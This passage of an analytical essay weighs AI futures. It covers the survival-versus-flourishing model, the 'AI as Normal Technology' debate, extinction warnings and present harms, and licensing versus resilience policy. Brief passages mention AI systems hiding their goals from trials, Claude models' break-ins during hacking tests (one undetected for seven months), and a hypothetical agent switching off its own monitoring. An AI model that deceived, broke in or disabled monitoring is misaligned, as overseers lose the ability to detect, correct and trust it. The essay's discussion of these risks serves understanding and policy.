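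The model makes Surviving and Flourishing look like separate targets, but the worlds most likely to suffer a catastrophe may also have the least to lose. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely states of the world:

| | Well-run world | Badly-run world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 2% | 38% |
| Flourishing | 19% | 1% |

The average risk is again 20%, and average Flourishing is again 10%. But 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly-run world, so preventing one probably saves a future worth only 1%. The futures saved are worth 1.9% on average, so removing all risk would add about 0.4 percentage points to the expected value of the future, instead of two.

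The link could also run the other way. If AI methods can become far more efficient, a takeover is more likely, but a civilisation that avoids one can achieve more with the same computers. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is probably weaker, though they call the question debatable.

In the two-state example, turning the badly-run world into the well-run one would do the most good. Its expected value would rise from 0.6% (62% × 1%) to 18.6% (98% × 19%). Better institutions and wiser leaders might achieve this, and promoting them counts as work on both survival and Flourishing.

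### Futures worse than extinction

MacAskill and Trammell assume that Flourishing is positive. If it were negative, making survival more likely would make the expected future worse. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the product model can't represent this, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result. A civilisation could spread suffering wildlife or mistreated digital minds across the galaxy, and helping it grow more powerful would do harm. Moorhouse replies that the essays leave such futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they are very unlikely or unimportant.

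MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. As an invented example, suppose that surviving futures contain, on average, good things worth 12% of the best feasible future and bad things worth 2%. Flourishing is 10% if both have equal weight, but 4% if the bad things count four times as much and −8% if they count ten times as much. In this example, whether survival is good at all depends on which weight in his range is right. MacAskill expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad things, and thinks the worst futures are hard to do anything about. He therefore leans towards making good futures better, but is far from certain.

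### Disagreement about what a good future is

People who want to improve the future may also want incompatible things. Moorhouse contrasts those who think a great future must remain recognisably human with those who think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both groups want to avoid an obvious catastrophe, but they might disagree deeply about what should come next.

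MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He imagines a world with very little existential risk, in which people with many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible and people make major decisions thoughtfully. For anyone who now expects a mediocre future, reaching viatopia would be an existential eucatastrophe.

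The essays compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small, distant island, and give several reasons why the ship will probably miss. A reader in the discussion thread objected to aiming at such a narrow target. The reader would rather improve the ship, so that society reliably moves to better places even if it never finds the island. Viatopia largely accepts this. Most of MacAskill's proposals, such as temporary laws and better advice, improve the ship, and they would be worth considering even if common-sense utopia is about as good as the future can get.

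Viatopia still isn't neutral between the two groups Moorhouse describes. People who think the future must stay human have a reason to rule out successors now, while they can, but viatopia would leave that choice open.

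## Does presenting the future as utopia or extinction lead to bad decisions?

Anyone who weighs survival against flourishing assumes that AI could lead to a future close to the worst or the best possible. The worst case became a political issue in 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, in which AI experts and public figures said that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September.

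Critics object to presenting AI's future as utopia or extinction for different reasons. Some think these outcomes are too improbable to plan around. Others say that focusing on them draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing, that the language serves AI companies or repeats religious patterns, or that it leads governments to the wrong policies. Evidence for one complaint often doesn't support another. An experiment can test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about discrimination, but it can't show how likely extinction is. Likewise, evidence that a company profits from a warning doesn't make the warning false.

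### AI as an ordinary technology

The most developed case against both extremes comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who also think estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades and with people in control throughout.

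They distinguish four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. They argue that faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much from it only after they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

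Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the sepsis. AI systems also take longer to learn where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades because developers had to keep each round of practice on real roads safe.

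Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control very capable AI by limiting its power. A company can restrict which systems an AI agent may use, stop it automatically when something looks wrong, and audit its work. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI and telling it exactly what to do. They also think the market often rewards caution. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and did better than its competitors, while Cruise lost its licence and later shut down. The market rewarded caution less in social media, partly because it is hard to trace social harm to a particular product. Their essay leaves out military AI, which is a large gap because armies are among the most likely to give AI dangerous powers.

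Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative danger. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. This is a good answer to worries about AI that takes orders too literally, but early trials wouldn't expose a system that hides its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem that better AI will help to solve. They may be right, but METR's reviewers couldn't confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models in 2026, so engineers haven't solved the problem yet.

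*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters behind *AI 2027* at the AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. It also argues that the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A hospital's caution, for example, doesn't slow a company that uses its own models for research.

The two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Measured adoption depends largely on what researchers count. In August 2024, for example, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but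 it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project also disagree about what to do when nobody knows whether a danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if more research could show that it is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the matter. The AI Futures Project objects that unknown facts, such as what a particular leader is planning, could settle the risk of nuclear war too. It compares dismissing speculative risks to how some commentators dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because they thought a pandemic depended on too many unproven assumptions. Classifying risks as speculative helps in deciding what to research, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research, but it gives no reason to treat those risks as zero in the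 meantime.

### What 2026 has added

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that no new breakthrough should make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities grow quickly. AI's success at very hard mathematics is therefore weak evidence against their view. The economy is a better test, and so far it has matched their expectations. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, cites the writer Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

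This evidence does little to separate the two views, though, because both sides predicted stable employment figures. The AI Futures Project also expects ordinary economic effects until AI can automate nearly everything people do. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (July 2026), a group of economists and AI researchers that includes 16 Nobel laureates warned that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Their statement is a forecast, so it can't refute slow diffusion, but it shows that not everyone who studies such historical patterns is convinced this one will hold.

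The best evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor comes from inside the AI companies. In October, METR tentatively credited AI with most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, which fits the AI Futures Project's claim that AI companies adopt AI quickly. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and conceded that such AI would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. AI doesn't fully improve itself yet, but a rapid speed-up in research makes it hard to defend the claim that the field is nowhere close.

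Kapoor and Narayanan have also acknowledged progress in AI agents. In a May 2026 post in *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues wrote about Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the records of the run, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agents had copied existing software. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues still accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks almost alone for very long periods.

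Such agents may still be too unreliable for many jobs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Kapoor, Narayanan et al., Berkman Klein Center, 2026) recommends that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that completes 95% of tasks correctly might be very helpful to a programmer who checks its work, but a pharmacy couldn't use it unsupervised. Requirements like the pharmacy's could keep adoption slow even as test scores rise.

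In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, so the prediction still stands but will fail if AI improves much further. They also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This is harder to test because, as they point out, most experiments ask people only to change an opinion or give up a small sum.

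The record on controlling AI is mixed. The Claude models' break-ins during hacking tests resulted from an ordinary configuration error. Anthropic found them through routine searches of its records, though one went undetected for seven months. External limits on AI can work only if people set them up correctly, and a company under pressure to move fast will make mistakes.

### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

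Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Researchers in AI safety have focused more on catastrophes and loss of control. The two groups share an interest in restraining AI companies, but they compete for funding, press coverage and politicians' time. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that sided with the ethics researchers, saying that "narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and calling for discussion of "actual risks" instead.

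*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of existential risk make people less concerned about present harms. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different accounts of AI's risks in three online experiments. Participants worried more about present harms, such as job losses and discrimination, than about threats to humanity. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms.

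*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites this result as support for the claim in its title. But worries are complements only if one strengthens the other, and the experiments found that one left the other unchanged. The experiments also can't show the effects of years of headlines.

Institutions may behave differently from individuals. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a parliamentary committee that has time for ten hearings and spends three on extinction has only seven left for other topics. According to the review, the experiments do not show how warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulation. To find out, researchers would need to compare what legislators and funders did before and after 2023 with what they would probably have done without the warnings.

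The AI Futures Project argues that more work goes into AI ethics than into existential risk. It says that papers on topics such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also estimates that Microsoft alone has over 400 people working on responsible AI, compared with about 125 alignment researchers at all companies combined. These rough estimates come from one side of the dispute and extrapolate from a 2022 count. They still make it hard to believe that concern about existential risk has taken over the field, though work on present harms might have grown faster without that concern.

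*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks for weak steps in the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. In one version of the argument, such talk causes the distraction by increasing hype and investment. But ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract investment, more interest in AI might also bring more attention to its faults. The paper does accept that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

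Warnings of extinction may also fail to persuade many people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the strongest. The huge audience for Jacob Coxon's resignation post shows that extinction can attract attention, but reading a post is much easier than campaigning for a law. People who want safety laws might win more support by talking about risks to children.

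### Company interests and apocalyptic language

A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, and may be suggesting that only its own experts understand the danger. People therefore have good reason to check what AI executives say about risk, but some evidence fits poorly with the theory that companies invented the danger for profit. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government for tools to slow AI down. California's bill SB 1047, which drew heavily on fears of catastrophe, would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable for harm, so a company hoping to avoid regulation would have had little to gain from it.

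Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic case for existential risk in 81 peer-reviewed articles, selected from 233 they found in two databases. They conclude that many make bold claims without enough support, describe AI as if it were a person, and neglect the companies and infrastructure that AI depends on. Some authors assumed that machines would become conscious but didn't explain how. Bareis and colleagues think such speculation gets in the way of regulating present harms.

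Bareis and colleagues' criticism is fair to the articles it covers, but those articles may not contain the best arguments. They note that most of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals, and their search dates from September 2024. Their account of the politics is less convincing. They say close ties between Vice President JD Vance and investors such as Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, yet they also call Andreessen an accelerationist. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which analyses manifestos about AI, treats accelerationists as a separate group that wants to unleash the technology.

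Stories in which AI leads to either paradise or destruction resemble many religious prophecies, and Elon Musk used religious language in 2014 when he warned that humanity risked "summoning a demon". *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the reasoning of people who argue about AI risk. Two speakers in it attributed public fear of AI to fiction and culture, and another thought that some men fear AI because it threatens their status. Religion, culture or worry about status might explain why people believe AI is dangerous, but that wouldn't show that the belief is false.

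Presenting the future as utopia or extinction can distort facts, however. HIIG's *Forget the killing machine*, from an internet research institute in Berlin, criticises a 2026 press article that quoted Dario Amodei as putting the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 25%. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", not just for extinction. A journalist who thinks of only two possible outcomes can easily report any very bad outcome as extinction, and readers then draw conclusions about extinction from a number that also covers other outcomes.

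### Resilience or restriction

The hope of utopia can distort policy as well. Nick Bostrom's calculation about longer lives, for instance, justifies almost any risk only if people compare building superintelligence now with never building it, and ignore the option of delay. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if people expect AI to bring abundance by itself, governments may neglect support for workers who lose their jobs, as well as the training, public data and electricity grids that would help people benefit from AI.

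They think fear leads to a different mistake, an attempt to stop dangerous AI by limiting who can build or use it. They call this nonproliferation, after the treaties on nuclear weapons, and prefer resilience, society's ability to absorb harm from AI and recover, whatever the source of the harm. They group the measures into four kinds:

- protecting institutions that help society cope with shocks, such as a free press and fair labour markets
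- building knowledge and skill, for example by funding research and hiring technical experts in government
- preparing for specific dangers with early warning systems, incident reports and better tools for defenders
- spreading AI and its regulation more widely, through open models, competition and several independent regulators

They expect the first three kinds to help whatever happens, but accept that the fourth could make superintelligence harder to control.

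Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing needed to build AI will stay as hard to obtain, so they share the worry that enforcement would become more intrusive as training gets cheaper. Relying on a few permitted models also creates shared weaknesses. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could likewise affect every product built on it.

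Their May 2026 essay is mainly about what they call extraordinary measures, which restrict people before any harm has occurred, restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. In the 1990s, for example, the American government tried to control encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer. It eventually gave up, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. A more recent example is the government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued a month after the essay appeared.

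Resilience has worked before in cybersecurity. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws, and anyone could download the tools. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that teenagers could bring down major websites for a time, and they expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to face a similar period with AI.

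Restriction and resilience can also work together. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner points out that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and wants people to use it to build defences. Project Glasswing used a shorter buffer in this way.

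The AI Futures Project doubts that such defences would stop a superintelligence. A good password protects people from ordinary criminals, but not from a national intelligence agency that wants their data. Giving defenders AI won't help if their AI is misaligned too. The group also questions whether spreading AI widely makes a government more adaptable. A government that had to cut off a terrorist group's funds quickly would find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

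Resilience is therefore a better strategy for harms that people can survive and correct than for a takeover that leaves them unable to correct anything. Governments have neglected it even for harms that people can survive. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, all of which the American government is bad at providing, while restricting a few companies may take only an order from the president. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes resilience a core part of national competition over AI, an argument that might appeal to officials who care more about rivals than about safety.

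### Policies that help in one future and harm in another

The two sides recommend opposite policies partly because they are preparing for different futures. Limiting advanced AI to a few closely watched developers could prevent a takeover if superintelligence is near, but it would mostly make a few companies more powerful if AI is a normal technology. The scores in the table are invented, with 0 for doing nothing.

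| Policy | Score if AI is normal | Score if superintelligence is near | Average if superintelligence is 10% likely | Average if it is 40% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing of a few developers | −4 | +16 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| Support for open models | +3 | −12 | +1.5 | −3.0 |
| Audits and incident reports | +1 | +2 | +1.1 | +1.4 |

Licensing is worthwhile only if superintelligence is more than 20% likely, and open models are worthwhile only if it is less than 20% likely. Audits help a little in both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this and look for policies that are helpful, or at least harmless, even if their own assumptions are wrong. Open models fail this test, unlike audits, yet Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments "cautiously pursue" them for now. They seem to rely on an unstated judgement that superintelligence is unlikely.

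A compromise can be worse than either choice. If a government licenses only some developers, it does half as much damage to competition, for a score of −2, but a superintelligence could still come from an unlicensed developer, so the benefit falls from 16 to 2. The compromise then does more harm than good on average if superintelligence is less than 50% likely, whereas full licensing is worthwhile above 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against blending the two views of the future, because they rest on different ideas of what causes change. A forecast halfway between them may describe a world that neither side has reason to expect.

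Even a small chance of an extreme outcome can determine whether a policy is worthwhile. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that critics of existential risk ignore a basic principle of risk management: the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should prepare for it. If licensing were worth 400 instead of 16 when superintelligence is near, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%. But restrictions can have extreme consequences too. If licensing also raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one percentage point, and that dictatorship counted as a loss of 400, the threshold would double to about 2%. People who use small probabilities to justify a drastic measure therefore also have to look for small chances that the measure itself would cause extreme harm.

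### Measures both sides accept

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and another co-author of *AI 2027*. The idea came from a two-day workshop that July, where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The statement lists 11 points of agreement. Both sides expected AI to behave like a normal technology until it could do virtually everything top human experts do. They also agreed that if such AI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all.

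Some of the forecasts the opponents shared are now out of date, and their agreement had made these forecasts look more reliable than they were. They thought AI this capable would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself early that year. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, and the AI Futures Project now expects much faster progress than it did then.

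Their policy proposals have aged better. Both sides want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government and no AI control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also want companies to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and governments to watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret. None of this requires agreement about when superintelligence will arrive, but it has still been hard to achieve. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had yet to see concrete federal action on shared proposals such as audits and transparency rules.

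Some researchers have also tried to connect AI ethics and AI safety in theory. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated propaganda destroys trust in public institutions, a government will find it harder to respond to a pandemic or negotiate a treaty. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden AI takeover from an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can't recover.

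Narayanan and Kapoor think such accumulated harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. The disagreement over whether they are existential matters less in practice than the one about licensing. If companies had to report serious failures, regulators could learn about both a hiring system that discriminates against women and an agent that switches off its own monitoring. They could act on either report without first deciding which kind of harm matters more.
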